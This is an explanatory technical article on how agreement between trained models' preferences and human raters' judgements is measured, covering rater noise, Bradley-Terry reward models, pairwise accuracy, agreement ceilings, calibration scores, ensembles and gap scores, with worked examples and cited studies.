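# Metrics for agreement between trained models' preferences and human raters

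## What is compared: model scores and human judgements

Agreement metrics measure how closely a trained model's preferences match the judgements of human raters, who score responses to prompts or choose between them. The models are mostly language models, which developers train on these judgements so that they write more of what people liked. A trained model has preferences in a loose sense, because it can score or rank responses that no rater ever saw. Developers use its scores in place of human judgements to steer further training or to compare systems, and they use agreement metrics to check how well the scores can stand in for those judgements.

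Agreement metrics compare people's judgements with the model's. Researchers can obtain each in several ways, which can give different answers about the same responses, so two studies that report "agreement with humans" may have compared quite different things.

### Human records and their noise

The simplest human judgement is a rating, in which a rater reads one response and gives it a number, typically on a scale of 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. In a choice, the rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one, sometimes also saying how much better it is. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, had five options running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". When several people judge the same pair, their choices give a vote share, the proportion who picked a given response. Vote shares are uncommon. Chen, Malladi and colleagues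 (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets either relied on one rater per pair or published only the aggregated result.

Value questionnaires ask people how much they care about, say, security or tradition, or what they think about public issues, rather than asking them to judge particular responses. Researchers then compare the resulting profile with a model's answers. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes values, which guide a person across situations, from preferences, which rank the options in front of someone. Its example is a teacher who values consistency and has always refused thesis extensions, but who would grant one after a family emergency. An assistant that had learned only from the past refusals would get this case wrong. The paper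 cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

All of these records contain noise, which can be seen most directly by asking the same person twice. Ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The "slightly" group had only 29 judgements, so its figure is hard to distinguish from 50%, and the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. Still, the raters reversed or withdrew about a third of their own choices, which limits how well any model can match them.

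Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined why raters score the same content differently. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater presumably had no opinion to record. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer given because the form required one. Other raters respond to something real but form their judgement on the spot. One of them scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the reply looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. A few ratings looked like misreadings. Among 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed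 in the moment. Across all pairs of closely similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM, about 20% differed by 15 points or more.

Some of this noise does not average out over many raters. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, so the errors lean in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that working conditions shift a rater's judgements during a session. Repeated ratings also cannot reveal some errors. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may be perfectly consistent while answering a different question.

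Vote shares also have sampling error. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per pair, which is a lot for this field. But if 60% of the wider population favours a response, the share in a panel of 25 will often fall anywhere between 40% and 80%. With a single rater, the recorded share can only be 0 or 1, whatever the population thinks.

Agreement also depends on whether raters score items or compare them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert rated the paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more when comparing paintings (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is complete agreement) than when rating them (0.697). This is probably because people use a rating scale differently, so that one expert's 3 is another's 4. Pairwise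 comparison avoids this problem.

People's ratings of language-model responses can conflict with their choices between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, converted people's ratings into implied choices and compared these with actual choices on the same pairs. The two disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This count is strict because it includes pairs with equal ratings but a definite choice, and the disagreements were concentrated among responses of similar quality. The evaluation format also changed which system ranked higher. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models to select responses, one trained on choices and the other on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. When people evaluated the selected responses by choosing, the choice-trained system improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people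 gave ratings instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is the most common device for turning human choices into scores. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(y) for a response y to a given prompt. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

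P(y1 preferred to y0) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y0)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training corrects the model more strongly in the second case.

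Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the constant cancels. A reward of 4 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this cancellation in its derivations.

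Unlike a reward score, a rating of 4 out of 7 has a fixed place on its scale, so the two are not directly comparable. One remedy is to train the reward model to predict ratings instead of choices, as Bansal and colleagues did for one of their models. Zhao and colleagues instead used experts' comparisons to rank paintings, then mapped the ranking onto the 1-to-5 scale, using paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors.

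### Probabilities and answers

"The model's preference" can mean the scores of a reward model or either of two properties of the language model itself. One is the probability the language model assigns to each response, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Under this definition, the model prefers the response it is more likely to write. The other is the answer it gives when shown both responses and asked which is better.

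The probabilities that models assign to responses are a poor guide to which responses raters chose, even when the models were trained on raters' choices. Chen and colleagues tested several such models and found that the chosen response had the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on most of the common datasets. Part of the reason is that raters tend to choose longer responses, while each additional token lowers a response's probability. On one validation set, the models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

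A deeper reason is that this kind of training moves probabilities relative to where they started. Chen and colleagues derived what a perfectly trained model would do with a pair if it knew the true vote share s for y1:

new ratio of y1 to y0 = old ratio × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β).

Here β is a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point, with larger values allowing less movement. Suppose 75% of raters favour y1, β is 1, and y1 was a thousand times less likely than y0 under the starting model. Training multiplies the ratio of y1's probability to y0's by 3, from 1/1000 to 3/1000, so the model still writes y0, the response most raters rejected, about 333 times as often as y1. Responses can also be scored by their implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one. The implicit reward of y1 is higher than that of y0 by ln 3,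 or about 1.10, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference to exactly 75%, the raters' vote share. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the probability ratio by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and both measures would favour y1.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to tell valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99% of test pairs, but the model never produced a valid route when asked to. They also compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models built from the same language models and trained with the same data and loss. The ordinary reward models did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, while the implicit rewards did as well or better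 when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Two scores can therefore rank responses differently even when they come from nearly identical training.

Asking the model directly seems closest to what a human rater does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reproduces a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to ignore the order and length of the two responses. Order can change the verdict, so Bansal and colleagues put every pair to GPT-3.5-Turbo in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped. The available answers also matter. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 language models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned all of those answers into apparent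 preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise warns that the extracted preferences can depend on the wording of the question, and advises checking them against real people where possible.

A model's judgements also don't always agree with its own output. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 model wrote an example to match a list of attributes and then, as evaluator, judged that the example did not match them.

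Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared reward models and language models directly. They used two datasets of safety-related choices to infer how human raters ranked principles such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful" when these conflicted, and did the same for the models. The reward models they trained on the human choices ranked 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. Language models trained against those reward models, when asked which response was better, did so for 44% to 71% of the pairs. The same language models had already disagreed with the raters on 39% to 69% of the pairs before this training, so the reward models' closer agreement with the raters did not carry over to the language models' answers.

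### What people prefer and what people write

A dataset of human-written responses with votes is also ambiguous, because it records both which responses people liked and what people write when asked a question. People may want an assistant to be patient and thorough even when their own answers are short and offhand.

Yuan and colleagues treat human behaviour and human preference as separate targets. They represent behaviour as a distribution over responses and preference as a reward on those responses. Optimising for the reward multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β again limits the movement, and then rescales the total to 1. Say that 80% of people answer a question briefly and 20% at length, and that voters favour the long answer four to one. The long answer's reward is then higher by ln 4, and with β at 1 its weight before rescaling rises from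 0.2 to 0.8, equal to the brief answer's. A model that started as a perfect imitation of the public would end up writing long answers half the time, which is closer to what people prefer but further from what they do.

One set of experiments used posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had written all the responses and cast all the votes. Compared with equal weights, giving popular responses more weight in training improved the fit to held-out votes but worsened the fit to held-out human writing. Shuffling the weights at random also worsened the fit to human writing in all forty trials, so the loss comes from uneven weighting itself. In a separate test, a score that almost always distinguished human text from a model's text only weakly predicted raters' choices, and did no better than chance when the responses were of similar length. Comparing a model with human writing therefore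 cannot replace comparing it with human judgements.

### Four responses and three models

In a small example, raters score four responses on a scale of 1 to 7, and their average scores are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Three models score the same responses on the same scale, which avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero point. Each model is compared with the raters by averaging the absolute differences between its score and the raters' average score across the four responses.

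| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Model A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Model C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Models A and B miss every response by exactly 1. Model C misses by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which also averages to 1.0. All three models are therefore equally close to the raters by mean absolute error, but few readers of the individual scores would consider them interchangeable. This raises the question of how the models differ and what information a single metric would have to retain to show the difference.

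## Agreement on order: pairs, rankings and vote shares

The three models in the table look equally close to the raters but order the four responses differently. Model A ranks them exactly as the raters do, Model B swaps two neighbouring pairs, and Model C gives every response the same score. Metrics of order detect these differences. They also suit reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero point and so cannot be compared directly with a rating scale.

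### Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model favours the response the human chose. Four responses make six pairs. If the response with the higher average score from raters counts as the human choice in each pair, Model A gets all six right. Model B gets four right, or 67%, because it reverses responses 1 and 2 and responses 3 and 4.

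Model C's accuracy depends on how the metric treats ties. It is 0% if a tie counts as an error, 50% if a tie earns half a point, and 100% under the definition that Chen and colleagues used, which counts a tie as correct. The choice rarely matters for reward models, because they almost never give two responses exactly the same score. It matters a great deal for a language model that grades responses from 1 to 5, where ties are common. Ties declared by human raters raise the same problem. To measure how far raters disagreed on a pair, Jiang and colleagues split each "equally good" vote evenly between the two responses.

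Kendall's tau summarises a whole ranking with the same pair counts:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for Model A, (4 − 2)/6 or 0.33 for Model B, and 0 for Model C. A complete reversal would give −1. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two carry the same information. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties and is undefined for Model C because the denominator becomes zero. Spearman's correlation, also popular, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For Model B it is 0.6, almost double the tau for the same ranking, so a Spearman figure from one study cannot be compared with a tau from another.

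Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model agrees with the raters on 75% of pairs. If the labels are "first response" and "second response", and the order is random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.5. Suppose the labels are instead "longer" and "shorter", and the raters and the model each pick the longer response 80% of the time. Their shared preference for length alone would make them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of pairs, so kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.22. The second figure is more useful to a developer who suspects that the model has learned little beyond a preference for length, but readers need to know which labels were used to calculate it.

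None of these measures reflect how far apart scores are. Model A scores every response a point too high and still gets full marks. So would a model with scores of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 7, although it rates three responses as nearly equal and the fourth as far better. Errors also count the same whatever their size. Model B's two errors involve responses that the raters scored one point apart. A model that moved the raters' least favourite response from last place to second would also make two errors and score 67%, but one of those errors would reverse a two-point difference.

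### The agreement ceiling

An accuracy of 75% can be the best possible result. Suppose 75% of raters favour one response in every pair, and the test compares the model's choice on each pair with that of one randomly chosen rater. A model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with the rater 75% of the time. No model that sees only the prompt and the responses can do better, because these don't show whether the rater is in the minority. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore the majority share averaged over all pairs.

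When 75% of raters prefer one of two options, a model that always picks the majority option agrees with a random rater 75% of the time. Two random raters agree only 62.5% of the time, because both pick the majority option in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, of cases and both pick the minority option in 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. The model scores higher because it never picks the minority option. With a majority share of s, its advantage is (1 − s)(2s − 1), which is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when s is 75% and disappears when raters are unanimous or evenly split. The claim that a model "agrees with people more than they agree with each other" can therefore be true of a model with no special information about any individual's preferences.

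Accuracy also penalises a model for reproducing raters' disagreement. A model that exactly matched the raters' vote shares, choosing the majority response 75% of the time and the other response 25% of the time, would score 62.5%. It would score 75% if it always chose the majority response.

The ceiling depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the average majority share is again 75%, but two random raters now also agree 75% of the time, so the model no longer has an advantage. In general, if two raters agree on a share a of pairs, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Agreement of 62.5% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 62.5% to 75%. The upper end applies when every pair is equally contested, and the lower end when each pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

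Estimating the ceiling directly from recorded votes is harder than it looks. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give the average majority share for three datasets with several human raters per pair:

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% |

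Small panels inflate these figures, because one response can get more votes by chance. Three raters choosing at random would produce an average majority share of 75%, and four would produce 69%. The 74% for HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence of consensus. The 63% for MultiPref is lower than random choices would give, probably because of how ties were counted. Only the figure for summaries of Reddit posts is well above the level expected by chance, which is about 65% for seven or eight raters.

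Researchers can also raise the ceiling by using the majority vote of several raters as the test label. With three raters, the 75% in the example becomes 84%, because the majority matches the wider population's preference more often than a single rater does. With a very large panel, the ceiling approaches 100%. A model given information about the individual rater, such as their earlier choices, can also exceed the ceiling for models without it. To interpret an accuracy figure, readers therefore need to know who supplied the labels and how many votes each label combines.

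### Preference-tuned models in 2024

As described above, Chen and colleagues tested language models from 2023 and 2024 and found that most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets, judging by the models' own probabilities. One of those datasets, UltraFeedback, is much harder than the others because the model has to put four responses in exactly the right order. A random guess gets that order right about 4% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair.

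Rater disagreement does not explain the low scores. Chen and colleagues calculated an idealised accuracy, which is the accuracy each model would reach if training had met its objective perfectly. They took the model's probabilities before preference training, used the formula for perfect training to adjust them according to the recorded vote shares, and counted the pairs in which the majority's choice was then more probable. The result depends on the training setting β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

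| Model | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Idealised | Accuracy, raw | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The models fell short of the idealised figures by 19 to 59 points. Those figures are sometimes below 100% because even perfect training leaves some pairs in the wrong order. In the earlier example, where 75% of raters favoured a response that was initially a thousand times less likely than the other, perfect training reverses the order only if β is below about 0.16.

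Much of the shortfall comes from the training loss. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, the loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if it remains the less likely of the two. For example, suppose the chosen response starts a thousand times less likely than the rejected one and β is 0.1. If training makes it only ten times less likely, the loss on that pair drops from 0.69 to 0.49, but the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed a ranking, so the model's probabilities before training largely determined its accuracy afterwards.

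Whether this matters depends on the use. Chen and colleagues did not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with win rate, which is how often judges prefer a model's responses to another model's. The two rose together early in training, while the model was still close to its starting point, but moved in opposite directions once it was further away. A model can evidently write better responses while becoming worse at ranking other systems' responses by probability. The low figures from 2024 therefore apply to raw probabilities, and are weak evidence of how well reward models or language models acting as judges agree with raters.

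### Calibration to vote shares

Pairwise accuracy depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%. A model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%, whether the raters were nearly split or nearly unanimous. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters choose each response, so when it gives the first response a probability of 75%, about 75% of raters should choose it. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a reward model's scores into such probabilities, and a language model can state them directly.

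Expected calibration error (ECE) checks this in groups. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurred:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide errors because it averages over pairs with similar predictions. Suppose that 90% of raters favour the first response in half the pairs and 60% favour it in the other half. A model that predicts 75% for every pair has an ECE of zero, although it is wrong by 15 points on each one.

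The Brier score avoids this by averaging squared errors pair by pair. Researchers can compute it against single votes, as (p − y)² with y equal to 1 or 0, or against the vote share s, as (p − s)². The two are closely related. If a share s of raters favours the first response, the expected score against one random vote is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s).

The second term is the raters' disagreement, which no prediction can remove. At a 75% vote share, it is 0.1875. Averaging the votes of n raters divides it by n, but even a perfect model has some error when the panel is finite. Halpern and colleagues prove this result in general. Brier scores from datasets with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable, though the scores of two models tested on the same votes are.

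The next table shows these measures for the example in which 75% of raters favour one response in every pair. The responses appear in random order, and a tie counts as half a point.

| Probability given to the majority's choice | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score, single votes | Squared error, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

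Accuracy is the same for the first two models, although one assigns complete certainty to an answer that a quarter of people reject. The last two have the same ECE, even though the output of one carries no information about the raters' preferences. Only the squared errors give the best score to the model that matches the raters, and they score complete certainty no better than a 50% prediction.

### Training judges and ensembles on disagreement

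The Brier score can also be used to train a model to predict vote shares from single votes. Its expected value is lowest at p = s, so a model rewarded on single votes earns the highest average reward by stating the true share. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this to train language models as judges, and compared two ways of using about 50,000 votes. One trained the model on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each to write the resulting share. The other used reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)². The results below are for Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each.

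| Method | Squared error, vote share | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a probability | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| Untrained, probability of answering "A" or "B" | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Trained on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Trained on one vote per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

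Temperature scaling can improve calibration without changing accuracy. It divides the model's internal scores for the two answers by a constant, which makes every prediction less extreme but doesn't change which answer the model favours. Agreement stayed at 80.7%, while the squared error fell by more than a quarter. Temperature scaling also gave the lowest ECE in the table, below that of the best trained judge. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the other model in the study, training on single votes beat temperature scaling on ECE as well, with 0.102 against 0.153.

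Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single votes to the greater variety of prompts. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. A judge that gives B a 70% chance of winning should give it the same chance after the responses swap places. When asked to state a probability, the untrained Qwen model gave the same verdict in both orders for only 50% of pairs. Training on single votes raised this to 90%.

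The main weakness is that the votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model playing randomly assigned personas, rather than from people. The table therefore shows that a judge can learn a distribution of votes, but not whether real raters would produce that distribution. Li and colleagues ran one test with human labels, on 1,000 items from the PandaLM dataset that three experts had each judged. The Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with the majority on 73.2% of items, against a previously published 66.5% for GPT-4. A version trained with a logarithmic reward agreed on 73.6%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was much lower (0.52 against 0.62). These figures don't measure how well the judges predicted the split among the three experts.

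Halpern and colleagues represented disagreement among raters with an ensemble of reward models. Each model casts a weighted vote for the response it scores higher, and the ensemble counts as calibrated if its vote shares match the raters' on every pair. A single reward model voting this way always gives a vote share of 0% or 100%, so its squared error is at least 0.0625 when 75% of raters favour a response. Four equally weighted models could vote three to one and have no error on that pair.

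An ensemble should need few models, for the same reason that a poll can be small. If each of k models copied a randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error would be s(1 − s)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, it would be at most 0.01 for a population of any size. Developers can't copy raters' full preferences, however, so Halpern and colleagues trained the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, then readjusted the weights. They trained eight models for each of four datasets, the three above and one in which reward models had supplied the votes. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single voting model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

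That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of ensembles. A single reward model also avoids the limit if researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula to read its score differences as probabilities instead of votes. An ensemble adds several complete and internally consistent rankings, each of which a developer could use to train a different assistant.

These rankings need not belong to any real group of raters, because pairwise vote shares do not determine them. Suppose raters are split evenly on every pair of three responses. Half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. But the pairwise votes would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes B the favourite of half the raters. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can likewise have correct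 probabilities for every pair and incorrect ones for whole rankings. The reverse cannot happen, since the probabilities of whole rankings determine those of the pairs.

Thies and colleagues also tested ranking methods on real preferences, including people's rankings of German political parties and of films. A method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but its calibration became poor when they converted its predictions into a single score per item, as a reward model has. With fifteen films, there are more than a trillion possible rankings, so every predicted probability is tiny and ECE is close to zero however bad the model is.

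### Reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues then examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. In the five categories they used, each item has a prompt and four responses, one of which is correct. A reward model passes an item if it scores the correct response highest. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, and calculated ECE with ten bins for the leaderboard models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula.

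Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, though some did well on one measure and less well on the other. Calibration tracked the overall leaderboard score more closely than the score in any one category. Among the categories, the relationship was strongest for Focus, which tests whether a model notices off-topic responses, and for Safety. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, where a response must meet exact requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in these last two categories because one slip ruins a proof or breaks a formatting rule, whereas quality in Focus and Safety comes in degrees.

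This measures calibration to an answer key, which differs from calibration to vote shares. A reward model that gives the correct response a 95% probability on easy questions is well calibrated to the key. But if 30% of people prefer another response because it is friendlier, the same 95% is badly calibrated to raters. RewardBench 2 can show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, but developers need data with many votes per item to test whether it can identify questions on which people disagree.

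### Responses that divide raters

Jiang and colleagues' data suit this question because each response has 25 ratings. They took 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, 750 in all, and correlated the average ratings with scores from reward models, scores from language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that language models assigned to the responses. They repeated the calculation on the responses that raters disagreed about most, and again after removing responses with unusually high or low average ratings so that the rest were similar in quality. The paper's tables label the results as Spearman correlations, but its text calls them Pearson.

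| Source of scores | All 750 | 123 most disputed | 598 of similar quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 reward model | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, probability of the response | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The correlations fell in both groups. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are less well aligned with human judgement where people disagree or where responses are about equally good, and suggest this is because training data mostly contain clearer cases. They found the same pattern when they compared score differences within pairs.

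Some of the decline would occur even if the models were just as good on these responses. A correlation depends on how much the human averages vary and on the size of the model's errors. Suppose a model's scores equal the raters' averages plus random error, and the two correlate at 0.46. If researchers select responses whose averages have half the variance, the correlation drops to about 0.34 with no change in the errors. Removing unusually high and low ratings reduces the variance. Selecting disputed responses probably does too, since a response with scores from 1 to 5 tends to average near 3.

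With 123 responses, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the declines for GPT-4o and the Skywork model could be due to chance, though the decline for Qwen3-32B is harder to explain that way. The Tulu model's correlation was about zero on the 30 most disputed responses, but with so few responses, the measured correlation could easily be zero even if the true one were 0.3.

The overall correlations are also hard to interpret as measures of how well reward models rank responses, because they pool responses to 50 different prompts and Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary. A reward model could order the 15 responses to every prompt perfectly and still correlate poorly across all 750. This may partly explain why Nvidia's Nemotron-70B reward model reached only 0.08. Comparing responses within each prompt removes the problem but discards any information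 about which prompts received better responses overall.

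## Gap scores: one number for the distance

Gap scores start by subtracting the raters' score from the model's, so unlike metrics of order, they reflect the extra point that Model A gives every response. In the formulas below, h_i is the raters' average score for response i, m_i is the model's score for it, and n is the number of responses.

### Signed, absolute and squared gaps

The most common gap scores average the differences in three ways:

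mean signed gap = sum of (m_i − h_i) / n

mean absolute gap = sum of |m_i − h_i| / n

mean squared gap = sum of (m_i − h_i)² / n

Each formula takes the model's score and the raters' score for every response and returns one number. The mean signed gap is the difference between the model's average and the raters' average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and shuffling the model's scores among the responses would not change the result. The mean absolute gap ignores the signs, so errors don't cancel, but it doesn't show whether the model scores too high or too low. The mean squared gap also ignores the signs, and it gives large errors more weight, so one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point. Its unit is squared points, so researchers often report its square root.

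| | Gaps on the four responses | Mean signed | Mean absolute | Mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model C | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The mean signed gap separates A from the other two models, and the mean squared gap separates C, which has two errors larger than 1. Neither distinguishes all three, but splitting the mean squared gap into parts for level, spread and pattern does.

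The signed and absolute gaps are more useful together. Half their sum is the average amount by which the model scores too high, and half their difference (absolute minus signed) is the average amount by which it scores too low. These amounts are 1 and 0 for A, and both are 0.5 for B and C.

### Four metrics for predicted ratings

In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read what baseball fans wrote after a game and predict how each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10. They argued that no single metric could describe predictions that fail differently at different points on the scale, and reported four. The table gives their results on 9,961 surveys. The last row, calculated from the paper's counts of fans at each score, gives the results of ignoring the text and always predicting 9.

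| Prompt and model | Exact match | Within 1 point | Mean absolute gap | Mean signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised prompt, GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised prompt, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |
| Customised prompt, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |
| Always 9 | 16% | 65% | 1.96 | +1.32 |

The best configuration gets barely more predictions within one point than the program that always predicts 9, because almost two thirds of fans gave an 8, 9 or 10. The mean absolute gap shows that the models did learn something from the text. The share within one point is also about the same for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 with the generic prompt, although GPT-5.2 was exactly right less often and further off on average.

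Only the signed gap shows that all four configurations predicted scores that were too low on average. For the best one, the signed and absolute gaps imply that underestimates contributed 1.03 points to the absolute gap and overestimates 0.20, so about five sixths of its error came from underestimates. Fans often complained about queues or parking but still rated the day highly, and they didn't write how much the complaints had affected their rating. The customised prompt told the model not to give isolated complaints too much weight, which probably explains why its signed gap was smaller.

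All four numbers are averages over the whole scale. In the best configuration, the mean absolute gap was 0.42 for fans who gave a 10 and 2.05 for fans who gave a 6. A team with a smaller share of high ratings would therefore see a larger overall gap from the same model.

### Value profiles and ValueCompass

To compare the profiles that value questionnaires produce, researchers can use the L1 distance, also known as the Manhattan distance. It adds up the absolute differences over all K values:

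L1 distance = |m_1 − h_1| + |m_2 − h_2| + … + |m_K − h_K|.

Dividing by K gives the mean absolute gap again, with values in place of responses. The gaps on different values do not cancel each other out, but researchers usually average people's answers before subtracting, which cancels disagreements between people. If half of a group strongly supports a value and the other half strongly opposes it, the average is neutral. A neutral model then has a distance of zero on that value, even though nobody in the group is neutral.

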